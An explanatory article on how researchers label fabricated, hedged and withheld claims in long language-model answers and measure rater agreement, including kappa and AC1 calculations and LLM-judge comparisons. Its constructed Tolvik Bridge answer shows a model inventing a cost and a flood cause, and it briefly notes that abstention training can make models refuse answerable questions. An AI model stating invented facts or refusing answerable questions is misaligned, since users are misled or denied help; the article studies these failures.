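# Labelling fabrication and abstention in long AI answers: annotation schemes and rater agreement

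## Answers that mix supported, invented and withheld information

Long answers from language models often mix correct and incorrect statements. A biography may contain accurate dates, invented dates and an admission that some detail is missing. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people or other language models to label the answers. Published figures on "hallucination", the field's loose word for unsupported or false output, are based on these labels. Studies differ in how much text one label covers and in how many labels the reader may choose from. Both choices affect the resulting figure and how often two readers of the same answer agree.

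In a constructed example of a mixed answer, a user gives a model a short source text and asks for the history of the Tolvik Bridge, including its cost and builder. The source contains three facts: the bridge opened in 1931, Marta Lindqvist designed it, and it closed for repairs in 1974. The model returns five sentences: "The Tolvik Bridge opened in 1931, and Marta Lindqvist designed it. It cost 2.4 million kroner. It closed in 1974 after a flood. I could not find who built it. It was probably a local firm."

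The five sentences together are the *response*. A *claim* is a single statement in a response that a reader can check on its own. The opening sentence contains two claims, because the date could be right and the designer wrong. The flood sentence also contains two, because the bridge could have closed in 1974 for some other reason. The cost is the fifth plain claim. The source supports three of the five.

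Real answers contain even more claims per sentence. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 7.9 sentences and 34.7 facts, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A model's confidence can also vary within a sentence. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give the example of a sentence stating Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and date of birth, where a model may be confident about everything except the exact day.

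The price and the flood are *fabrications*, assuming that no record outside the source supports them either. A fabrication is a specific claim presented as fact without a basis in the source or in the world, and the word does not imply intent. Fabrications can appear alongside accurate material. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test whose makers checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the text that cited it. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of content errors fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%, which means many citations led to a real source that did not support the claim.

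The Tolvik labels here follow *source faithfulness*, which requires the given text to support every claim. A true price taken from somewhere other than the source would therefore count against the response, although it would be acceptable under *factual correctness*, which requires only that no claim be false.

An *abstention*, such as "I could not find who built it", is a statement that the model does not know or cannot answer, given in place of an answer. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses three categories: accurate responses, errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and its o4-mini 1%. The Tolvik response fits all three categories because it gives the correct opening date, invents a cost and abstains on who the builder was. It is a *partial abstention*,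 a response that answers some of what the user asked and withholds the rest.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, treat abstention as a scale from 0 (a plain answer) to 1 (full abstention), with partial abstention in between. Their example of partial abstention is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which is very close to the last two sentences about the bridge. They also note that some systems use a threshold to classify these partial cases as either an answer or an abstention.

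Studies give raters different instructions about *hedged claims*, which are claims made with stated doubt, such as "It was probably a local firm." *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classes an invented claim presented as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer given with hesitation as only an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does not count a non-committal answer as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim. *AbstentionBench* (2025) classes expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, which leaves it unclear whether a single "probably" qualifies.

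Hedging also differs from being vague. "It probably closed in 1974" keeps the exact year but expresses less confidence, whereas "it closed in the 1970s" is less specific but unhedged. Goren and colleagues' method replaces claims in which a model has low confidence with less specific ones instead of deleting them.

### Unit size and number of labels

Anyone who sets up a labelling study has to choose a unit, which may be the whole response, a sentence or a claim, and a type of label. A *two-class label* is one of two verdicts, such as supported or unsupported. A *graded label* is a value on an ordered scale with at least one middle value, such as "partially supported". Either type of label can be used with any of these units, and each combination gives a different result for the Tolvik response.

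| Unit judged | Two-class label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Unsupported: the response fails | Partially supported |
| Sentence or claim | Sentences: 1 of 3 supported (0.33). Claims: 3 of 5 supported (0.60) | Sentences: one supported, one partially supported, one unsupported; 1.5 of 3 with half credit (0.50) |

The whole response fails under the *all-claims rule*, by which a response passes only if every claim in it passes. The invented price alone would have been enough to fail it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. A three-sentence answer on the Battle of Gettysburg gave the correct dates and called the battle a turning point, as the source did, but added a figure of over 50,000 casualties that was not in the source. The sentence with that figure was labelled "Not Mentioned",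 and the whole response was labelled unfaithful.

The all-claims rule is simple, but it discards a lot of information. Min and colleagues compare two biographies in which 66.7% and 10.0% of the facts are supported, and both score zero under the rule. A graded label for the whole response would at least separate the Tolvik answer from one that is entirely invented. But both biographies would be labelled "partially supported", so a single middle value still wouldn't show how much of each is supported.

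Smaller units restore the proportions, but sentences and claims give different ones. Three sentences in the Tolvik answer assert something plainly, and only the first is fully supported, so the sentence score is 0.33. The claim score is higher, partly because the 1974 closure is now scored separately from the flood, and partly because the opening sentence now counts as two claims. Giving the flood sentence half credit raises the sentence score to 0.50. Splitting sentences into claims removes most of the need for half credit. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of Min and colleagues' method, cites this as an advantage of atomic facts, on the grounds that partial-support labels are subjective.

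None of these counts include the hedged guess. If a study treats it as a sixth, unsupported claim, the claim score drops to 3 of 6, or 0.50. The half-credit sentence score is also 0.50, for an unrelated reason, so a reader who sees only "0.50" cannot tell which scheme produced it. Deleting the abstention, "I could not find who built it", would leave every score in the table unchanged. Before computing scores, Min and colleagues exclude responses that abstain entirely, which removed 14.2% of ChatGPT's biographies.

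Agreement between raters depends on the same choices, whether a study reports it as a plain percentage or as a coefficient that allows for chance. Suppose one rater reasons that repairs imply flood damage and accepts the word "flood", while another rejects it, and they agree on everything else. If they give the whole response one of two labels, raw agreement is 100%, because both fail it over the price. If they label each sentence, they agree on two of three, or 67%. If they label each claim, they agree on four of five, or 80%.

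Published schemes often combine several of these options. Chen and colleagues had raters give each sentence one of four labels, with a separate box to tick when the answer amounted to "I don't know". The researchers then reduced the sentence labels to a two-class verdict for each response. Calling the dataset either "sentence-level" or "response-level" is therefore accurate but incomplete.

### Why studies need raters, and where the labels go

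A *rater* is a person or a model that assigns labels. Automatically comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer is cheaper than using raters, but it is a poor substitute, because an answer can share little wording with the reference and still be sound. To collect many hallucinations for their benchmark, TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues picked questions on which a commercial model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. Human raters then judged only 18.4% of that model's 1,006 responses unfaithful to the source.

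Human rating is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography. Many studies therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model used as a rater, which must itself be checked against human labels. On TRIVIA+, a judge gave the correct two-class verdict for 74.9% of responses. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a language model with web search labelled names and other entities in long answers. A human checked 50 of them and agreed with the model's label in 84% of cases. With only 50 items, that figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

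Developers use the labels to report hallucination rates, and how large an improvement looks can depend on whether they count claims or responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. The newer model made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines its response-level rate by whether the model makes any error, which is the all-claims rule. Both cards draw on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so neither gives a rate for everyday use.

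Error rates for claims and for whole responses may count different kinds of error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering the first GPT-5 models and two predecessors, shows the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. The two figures are 12.7% and 22.0% for the older model o3, and 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Since gpt-5-thinking made about seven and a half claims per response, roughly 29% of its responses would contain at least one error if its errors were independent. The restriction to major errors probably explains much of the gap between 29% and 4.8%, and errors clustering in a few responses may explain some of the rest.

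Researchers also use labels to test detectors, programs that flag hallucinations automatically. Inaccurate labels can inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues scored one detector against labels from an LLM judge and then against human-verified labels. Its F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms, was 0.929 on the judge's labels and 0.692 on the human-verified ones. The detector used the judge's prompt with a few examples added, so the two presumably shared many mistakes.

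Researchers can also exclude mixed answers before computing their results. In *HaluNet* (2025), raters gave each answer one of two labels but could mark it ambiguous if it was only partially supported, if the evidence was insufficient or if the reference answer was unclear. The researchers removed all 16 ambiguous examples and computed their results on the remaining 284. That is a small share of the dataset, but the same procedure could exclude a response like the one about the bridge.

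The remaining use is training. Wen and colleagues describe a dataset whose creators replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and then trained the model on the result. The model became better at abstaining, but other work in the survey found that such training can make models refuse questions they should answer. A rater's decision about which responses are wrong or uncertain therefore directly affects what the model later declines to answer.

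Detectors also learn from labels, and errors in the labels make them less accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained a detector on labels from an LLM judge or on deliberately corrupted labels, its F1 score fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Some detectors also need labels tied to exact words. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* presents a detector that works token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and avoids splitting answers into rewritten claims because these no longer line up with the original text. A label that fails the whole Tolvik response is of little use to such a detector because it does not mark "2.4 million kroner" as the place where the problem starts.

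## How agreement between raters is measured

Labels are only useful for reporting, testing or training if another rater would have assigned roughly the same ones. To check this, researchers have two or more raters label the same items and compare the labels. *Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With three raters, researchers can average this share over the three pairs or count only the items on which all three agree. If two raters call a claim supported and one calls it fabricated, that claim counts as one third in the pairwise average and as zero in the unanimous count.

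Raw agreement can be high even when raters answer at random. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of university statistics notes, describes a panel judging whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of observers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Two observers who each tossed a fair coin for every case would agree on 50%. If they answered at random but said "appropriate" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), which is more than the lowest-scoring pair's 60%.

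*Chance-corrected agreement* is meant to remove this effect. The usual formula is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is raw agreement and C is the agreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Gwet (2008) points out in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that the common coefficients use the same A and differ only in C, which depends on how each coefficient defines chance agreement.

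### One hundred claims and two labels

Suppose two raters label the same 100 claims as supported or fabricated. They agree on 92.

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: fabricated | 4 | 2 | 6 |

*Cohen's kappa* is the most popular of these coefficients. Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two raters and unordered labels (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999, *Beyond kappa*). Its chance agreement, C, is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Both raters call 94% of claims supported and 6% fabricated, so C is 0.94 × 0.94 plus 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

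*Fleiss' kappa* works with any number of raters. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. It pools all raters' labels and sets C to the sum of the squared shares of each label. Our two raters use the labels equally often, so Fleiss' kappa is also 0.29. The two kappas differ when one rater flags more claims than the other. Suppose one rater flags 30 of 100 claims as fabricated and the other flags 10 of those 30. Raw agreement is 80%, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.38. Cohen's kappa is higher because it uses how often each rater flags claims, and raters who differ in this would agree less often by chance.

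*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement between raters on the same item and E is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. The raters above produced 188 "supported" labels and 12 "fabricated" ones. Two labels drawn at random from these 200 would differ 11.3% of the time, and the raters actually differed on 8% of claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or 0.29. With unordered labels and this many items, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, but alpha can also handle missing labels and lets the researcher count some disagreements as larger than others.

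In *Randolph's kappa*, C is the agreement expected if raters picked labels at random, each with equal probability, regardless of how often they actually used each label. C is therefore 1/q, where q is the number of labels. With two labels, C is 0.5 and the coefficient is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.84. Gwet discusses the same formula under an earlier name, the G-index.

Gwet's own coefficient, *AC1*, is based on a different assumption, that a rater usually knows the right label and sometimes guesses. When at least one of two raters guesses between two labels, they agree half the time. How often anyone guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one of the labels. This is 1 when raters use both labels equally and close to 0 when they nearly always use the same one. Multiplying by one half gives C = 2p(1 − p). In the example, C is 2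 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. With more than two labels, C is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, divided by q − 1.

The same hundred claims therefore have an agreement of 0.29, 0.84 or 0.91, and none of these is a miscalculation.

### Why kappa falls when fabrications are rare

If the raters instead agree on 46 supported claims and 46 fabricated ones, with four disagreements each way as before, raw agreement is still 92%. Each rater uses each label half the time, so C is 0.5 for Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Randolph's kappa and AC1, and all four equal 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha also rounds to 0.84.

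Cohen's kappa equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the disagreements expected by chance. The raters disagree on eight claims in each set, but chance alone would produce 50 disagreements in the evenly split set and only 11.3 in the set with rare fabrications. Kappa is therefore 0.84 for the evenly split set and 0.29 for the other. The raters' flags also overlap less when fabrications are rare. In the evenly split set, each rater flags 50 claims and they share 46 of them. In the other set, each rater flags six and they share two.

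Because kappa depends on *prevalence*, the share of items that belong to a class, equally careful pairs of raters can get very different kappa values. Gwet derives a formula for kappa when two raters make independent errors and are equally accurate on both classes. The table applies this formula to two raters who each correctly label 95.8% of supported claims and 95.8% of fabricated claims.

| Claims actually fabricated | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
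|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The rows for 2% and 50% match the two sets of a hundred claims after rounding. Only the material differs between them. Kappa therefore shouldn't be used to compare raters when some labelled answers from a model that rarely fabricates and others labelled answers from one that often does.

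A sample balanced by label therefore also has a different kappa from a natural one. The raters in the table would have a kappa of 0.84 on a test set in which half the claims are fabricated, perhaps by altering true statements, but 0.29 on ordinary output with 2% fabrications. The balanced figure fairly describes how well they separate the two kinds of claim, but it doesn't apply to ordinary output. Selecting answers that are likely to be unfaithful, as in TRIVIA+, shifts kappa for the same reason, though by less.

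The effect of balancing a sample depends on whose labels the researcher uses. Suppose the researcher draws 50 claims that rater A called fabricated and 50 that A called supported from the natural sample. Rater B would agree on about 17 of the flagged claims (two in six) and 48 of the others. Raw agreement would fall to 65% and kappa would stay at 0.29, even though A's labels are balanced. Most of the claims that A flagged were actually supported, so the balanced sample includes A's mistakes along with the real fabrications.

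### The case for AC1 and the case against relying on it

Gwet's main objection to kappa is that it treats every rating as though it could have been a guess. If raters are sure about most items, he argues, most of their agreement isn't due to chance, and subtracting 0.887 for chance is far too much. In his example, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. In his simulations with a prevalence of 95% and raters who guessed on 5% of cases, kappa was 32% to 39% below what he defines as true reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% off. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) also favoured AC1 after a study of 67 patients in a personality disorder sample, although Gwet co-wrote the paper.

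The simulations are weaker evidence for AC1 than they look, because Gwet generated the data from the model behind it, in which raters are either certain and correct or guess evenly between the labels. Real raters can be certain and wrong, and an unsure rater may favour the more common label. AC1 also estimates guessing from how evenly raters use the labels. If half the claims are fabricated, two excellent raters will use both labels equally, and the formula will treat all of their ratings as guesses. Gwet acknowledges that AC1's bias is greatest near a prevalence of 50%. By his definition, the raters in the table above have a true reliability of 0.91 at every prevalence. AC1 matches this at 2% and falls to 0.84 at 50%.

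Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to comparing AC1 with kappa. Kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance, whereas AC1 compares it with an expected *disagreement* rate. For the hundred claims, the chance terms are 0.887 for kappa and 0.113 for AC1, which add up to 1, as an agreement rate and a disagreement rate should. AC1 therefore depends on prevalence too. If raw agreement stays constant as prevalence moves away from 50%, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

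Vach and Gerke also note that kappa is 0 when two raters' labels are unrelated, but AC1 can be positive or negative. The positive values can be very high. If two programs each flag 6% of claims at random, they will agree on 88.7% of claims, nearly always because neither has flagged the claim. Their expected kappa is 0, but their Randolph's kappa is 0.77 and their AC1 is 0.87. The raters who read the claims had an AC1 of 0.91, only 0.04 higher.

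## Unsupported claims and false claims

Two raters can both follow their instructions correctly and still disagree about a claim, because "fabricated" can mean either absent from the source or untrue. If the price of the Tolvik Bridge was not in the source but turned out to be true, for instance, it would fail on source faithfulness but pass on factual correctness. If the only labels are "fabricated" and "not fabricated", later readers cannot tell which question each rater was answering, and the split lowers kappa like any other disagreement.

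Whether raters should judge claims by support or by truth depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants only what is in the contract, without other claims added, even true ones. For a trivia question, the user wants a true answer, regardless of how much of it appears in the answer key.

Rashkin and colleagues stated the support criterion earlier, in a 2023 framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, which sets out when a statement is attributable to a given source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that people can make this judgment reliably. Attribution concerns only the relation between a statement and a source, so a false statement can pass if the source contains the same error.

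### Two definitions and four answers

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Jorma Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki define both criteria formally for questions that come with short reference answers. In their notation, a is the model's answer, R is the set of reference answers and c is a claim in a. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. A label of 1 marks a hallucination, and an answer that doesn't meet the condition gets 0:

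- Source faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c
- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))

An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. It fails on factual correctness if at least one claim contradicts the reference or states an untrue detail that is specific and checkable, such as a name or date. "True" here means only that raters judged the claim correct under the study's procedure. Both definitions use the all-claims rule.

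The table applies the definitions to the question "When did the Tolvik Bridge open?", with "1931" as the reference answer.

| Answer | Type | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1931." | Correct core answer | 0 | 0 |
| "In 1931, to a design by Erik Holm." | Correct core, false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "In 1929." | Wrong core answer | 1 | 1 |
| "In 1931, to a design by Marta Lindqvist." | Correct core, true addition | 1 | 0 |

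The criteria differ only on the true addition, that Lindqvist designed the bridge. This claim fails on faithfulness because the reference answer contains only a year. It passed in the earlier example because the source text named her. True claims will fail on faithfulness more often when the reference is shorter.

Under these definitions, if the reference contains no errors, every answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on faithfulness, because the reference can't support a claim that is untrue or that contradicts it. But an answer can fail on faithfulness and still be factually correct. A judge that applies faithfulness when researchers want factual correctness should therefore raise many false alarms and miss almost no incorrect answers.

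### Changing a judge's criterion

Researchers who test hallucination detectors can easily create this mismatch. They often have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then label its answers automatically by comparing them with the references. In several studies listed by Valjakka and colleagues, an answer passes if its score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, is above a cut-off (0.3 in one study, 0.5 in others). A correct answer that adds detail can fail because a smaller share of its wording matches the reference.

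To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs. One human rater gave each answer a single two-class label for factual correctness, checking the reference first and searching the web if the reference didn't settle a claim. A second rater independently labelled 300 of the pairs. The two raters agreed on 271 of these (90.3%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). The first rater found hallucinations in 38% to 51% of each model's answers, so prevalence probably did little to lower kappa.

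Seven LLM judges then labelled the 900 answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details as hallucinations, and stated that a claim doesn't contradict the reference just by being absent from it. The table compares each judge with the first human rater on Llama-3-8B's 300 answers. A false alarm is an answer that only the judge called hallucinated, and a miss is one that only the human did.

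| Judge | Cohen's kappa, faithfulness prompt | Cohen's kappa, factual prompt | False alarms / misses, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 / 1 | 20 / 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 / 3 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 / 13 | 23 / 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 / 16 | 17 / 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 / 14 | 23 / 37 |
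| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 / 12 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 / 36 | 13 / 85 |

GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.306 to 0.779 although the answers, references and human labels stayed the same. On Mistral-7B's answers, the faithfulness prompt produced 144 false alarms and no misses, and changing the prompt raised kappa from 0.021 to 0.619. A separate program that tests whether one text logically implies another did worse than most judges. With its standard cut-off, its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053 on the three models' answers, and at least 98% of its errors were false alarms.

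GPT-5.4's low scores therefore seem to reflect a literal application of the faithfulness prompt more than poor judgment. Claude Opus 4.7's scores changed much less, perhaps because it didn't penalize true additions even when the prompt ruled them out. The study doesn't establish the cause. No human labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the study also can't show which of these judges applied the prompt more accurately.

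Llama-3-8B got worse at judging its own answers. Under the factual prompt, it missed 85 of the 134 answers that the human had labelled hallucinated, even though all seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases covering the same rule. A judge that has been told the right criterion may still fail to apply it to real answers.

The factual prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, so clearer instructions could have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual prompt, and GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The table shows GPT-5-mini's Cohen's kappa with the first human rater.

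| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and by 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual prompt raised it by only 0.025, which could be chance. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa by 0.104 and increased false alarms from 266 to 317. The extra instructions may have made the judge stricter about a criterion the human rater wasn't using.

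The researchers also edited the answers instead of the prompt, removing elaborations from answers that a judge had labelled under the faithfulness prompt. When the judge labelled the edited answers, the share of factually correct answers that it flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Its label changed from a false alarm to a correct label for 45 answers, and from a correct label to a false alarm for four. Elaboration therefore explains somewhat more than half of the false alarms in this test. The rest may come from additions that remained after editing, or from mistakes that the judge would have made under either criterion.

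These results come from short references and three small answer models. With longer references, fewer true additions would lack support, so the gap between the criteria would probably shrink. The main comparisons also rely on one rater's labels, which nobody adjudicated, and the researchers didn't record how often that rater needed outside sources.

The answers were also short, because the researchers stopped each one at 96 or 128 tokens, which cut off 258 of the 900 mid-text. Under the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human on 4% to 5% of answers with up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with 96 tokens or more. Kappa between the two humans was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on truncated ones, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The overall kappa of 0.808 may therefore overstate agreement on answers several paragraphs long.

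### Facts and inferences missing from the source

Raters who all apply source faithfulness can still disagree about what a source supports, because their background knowledge differs. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article stating that the golfer Jack Nicklaus received six green jackets between 1963 and 1986. A model's summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater who knows that the winner gets a green jacket sees a paraphrase, while one who doesn't know this sees an unsupported claim. Attributable to Identified Sources relies on an idealised "generic hearer" to make such judgments. Ding and colleagues object that real raters differ in culture and expertise.

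The paper introduces a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document doesn't support alone but does support in combination with outside knowledge. A sentence is "Fabricated" only if the two together still don't support it and the document doesn't contradict it, since contradictions have their own label. Raters searched the web for outside evidence and had to cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent sentence.

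Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. On average, about 8% of a model's sentences were Out-Dependent. GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. If its share of Out-Dependent sentences is close to the average, counting them as hallucinations would raise its rate to about 14%.

The label identifies the disputed sentences but not which of them are acceptable. It covers both the green jacket and any obscure fact that a rater manages to find online. Anyone who uses the data to score a model still has to choose how to count these sentences, but they can change that choice later without labelling everything again.

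Inferences from the source cause similar disagreements. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, separate factual statements, which restate the source, from "cognitive" statements, which infer, explain or evaluate. One of their examples is a statement that a company's policy helps to keep underage customers away from its products. To judge such statements, they adapt legal rules on circumstantial evidence into three questions that raters answer in order:

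1. Is it reasonable to believe the statement? If not, it is "Misleading".
2. Does it follow logically from the source? If not, it is "Speculative".
3. Does it leave no other reasonable interpretation? If so, it is "Unequivocal", and otherwise it is "Reliable".

The flood in the Tolvik answer would be Speculative. A flood can close a bridge, but the source mentions only repairs.

Human raters agreed on 96.19% of sentences when they answered these questions in order, and on 91.51% when they chose directly among the four labels. These appear to be raw agreement figures, so they can't be compared with a kappa of 0.808. Splitting a difficult judgment into steps seems to help, since the disagreement rate fell by more than half.

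Tang and colleagues count Misleading and Speculative statements as hallucinations. By that count, models hallucinated 4.6 times as often in cognitive statements as in factual ones. The ratio depends on which categories count as hallucinations. Tang and colleagues would allow a fictional character to speculate but would hold a medical system to the Unequivocal standard. They also found that an LLM judge could wrongly accept true facts that were missing from the source and wrongly reject sound inferences from it.

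Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that a two-class label hides differences among the answers it marks as "supported". If a source says "The cat sat on the mat", an answer can quote the sentence, paraphrase it, deduce that the cat is able to sit, or say that an animal sat on the mat, which relies on the assumption that a cat is an animal. In a less artificial example, a report on a fictional company gave its "total revenue", and one commercial system used that figure to answer a question about "revenue". That answer relies on the assumption that the user meant total revenue.

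Sarkar and colleagues propose that raters label the relation between each statement and its source, such as quotation, paraphrase or deduction. They have not yet tested whether raters can tell these relations apart, and they acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as relying on an unstated assumption. Even the cat example is borderline. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of the document's background, so under their scheme the document alone would presumably support the statement about an animal.

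### Numbers that raters cannot trace

A rater can search a source for a number, but the same number may appear there with a different meaning. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied research papers written by AI agents and used the agents' saved result files as the source. Human raters gave each of 256 numerical claims one of four labels. "Traceable" meant that a file contained the value for the quantity described, and "wrong source" meant that the value occurred only for something else, such as a different experiment or metric. "Not found" meant that nothing in the available files supported the claim. The raters used "not a claim" for settings and extraction errors.

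Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 were labelled "wrong source" and six "not found". In one paper, for example, a multiplier of 1.57 matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A check that only searched the files for each value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, because most of the numbers appeared in them.

Two raters applied the four labels to 48 of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. After the first rater revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules, kappa rose to 0.89 and the raters agreed on 93.8% of the claims. The second rater had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases, which supports the changes, but 0.75 is the better estimate of how closely two people agree before anyone reviews their work. The first rater also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, and gave the same label to only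 75% of them, with a kappa of 0.56.

A "not found" label doesn't show that a value was fabricated. An agent may have computed the value without saving it, and some of the six numbers came from earlier publications. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone can't show that any of the six was fabricated. An automatic checker they built also failed to certify many traceable claims. Raters traced 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but they also traced 80 of the 126 it didn't.

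Factual correctness has a related gap when a claim can't be checked. If no record of the Tolvik Bridge's cost survives, the invented price still fails on faithfulness. But under Valjakka and colleagues' written procedure, a rater marks an answer as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or proves to be false. A rater who followed this literally would pass the price, because nobody can disprove it. Labelling it "fabricated" would also go beyond the evidence, since the model might have taken the figure from a document the rater never found. A separate "could not verify" label would record what the rater knows.

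## One two-class verdict for a whole response

In the simplest labelling scheme, a rater answers one yes-or-no question about the whole response, such as whether it contains any hallucinated information. This is quick, particularly for bad responses, because the rater can stop at the first confirmed error. It also matches a decision that users often have to make. For example, an editor can publish a generated summary of a court ruling or send it back, and would still have to turn a score of 0.6 into one of those two actions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also evaluates whole responses, testing whether long ones are consistent with a given document.

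A single verdict also needs no rules for splitting text or marking where an error begins and ends. Such rules cause disagreements of their own. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, notes that people who mark errors often select a longer phrase around the mistake. In the Tolvik answer, one person might mark "2.4 million kroner" and another "It cost 2.4 million kroner". Both found the same error, but their selections share only 18 of 26 characters, an overlap of 0.69. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of responses from models that use tools, counts a detector's selection as correct only if the overlap exceeds 0.75. Its response-level score avoids this problem because a response counts as hallucinated if any passage in it is hallucinated, wherever that passage starts.

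Raters can agree well on whole-response verdicts. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had three people judge whether each of 5,000 ChatGPT responses contained hallucinations, and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.811. The majority vote was "yes" for 977 responses (19.5%). If individual raters said "yes" about as often, two of them would have agreed on roughly 94% of responses. But Li and colleagues had chosen their thirty raters from a larger pool because their labels best matched the researchers' own, so less carefully selected raters might agree less.

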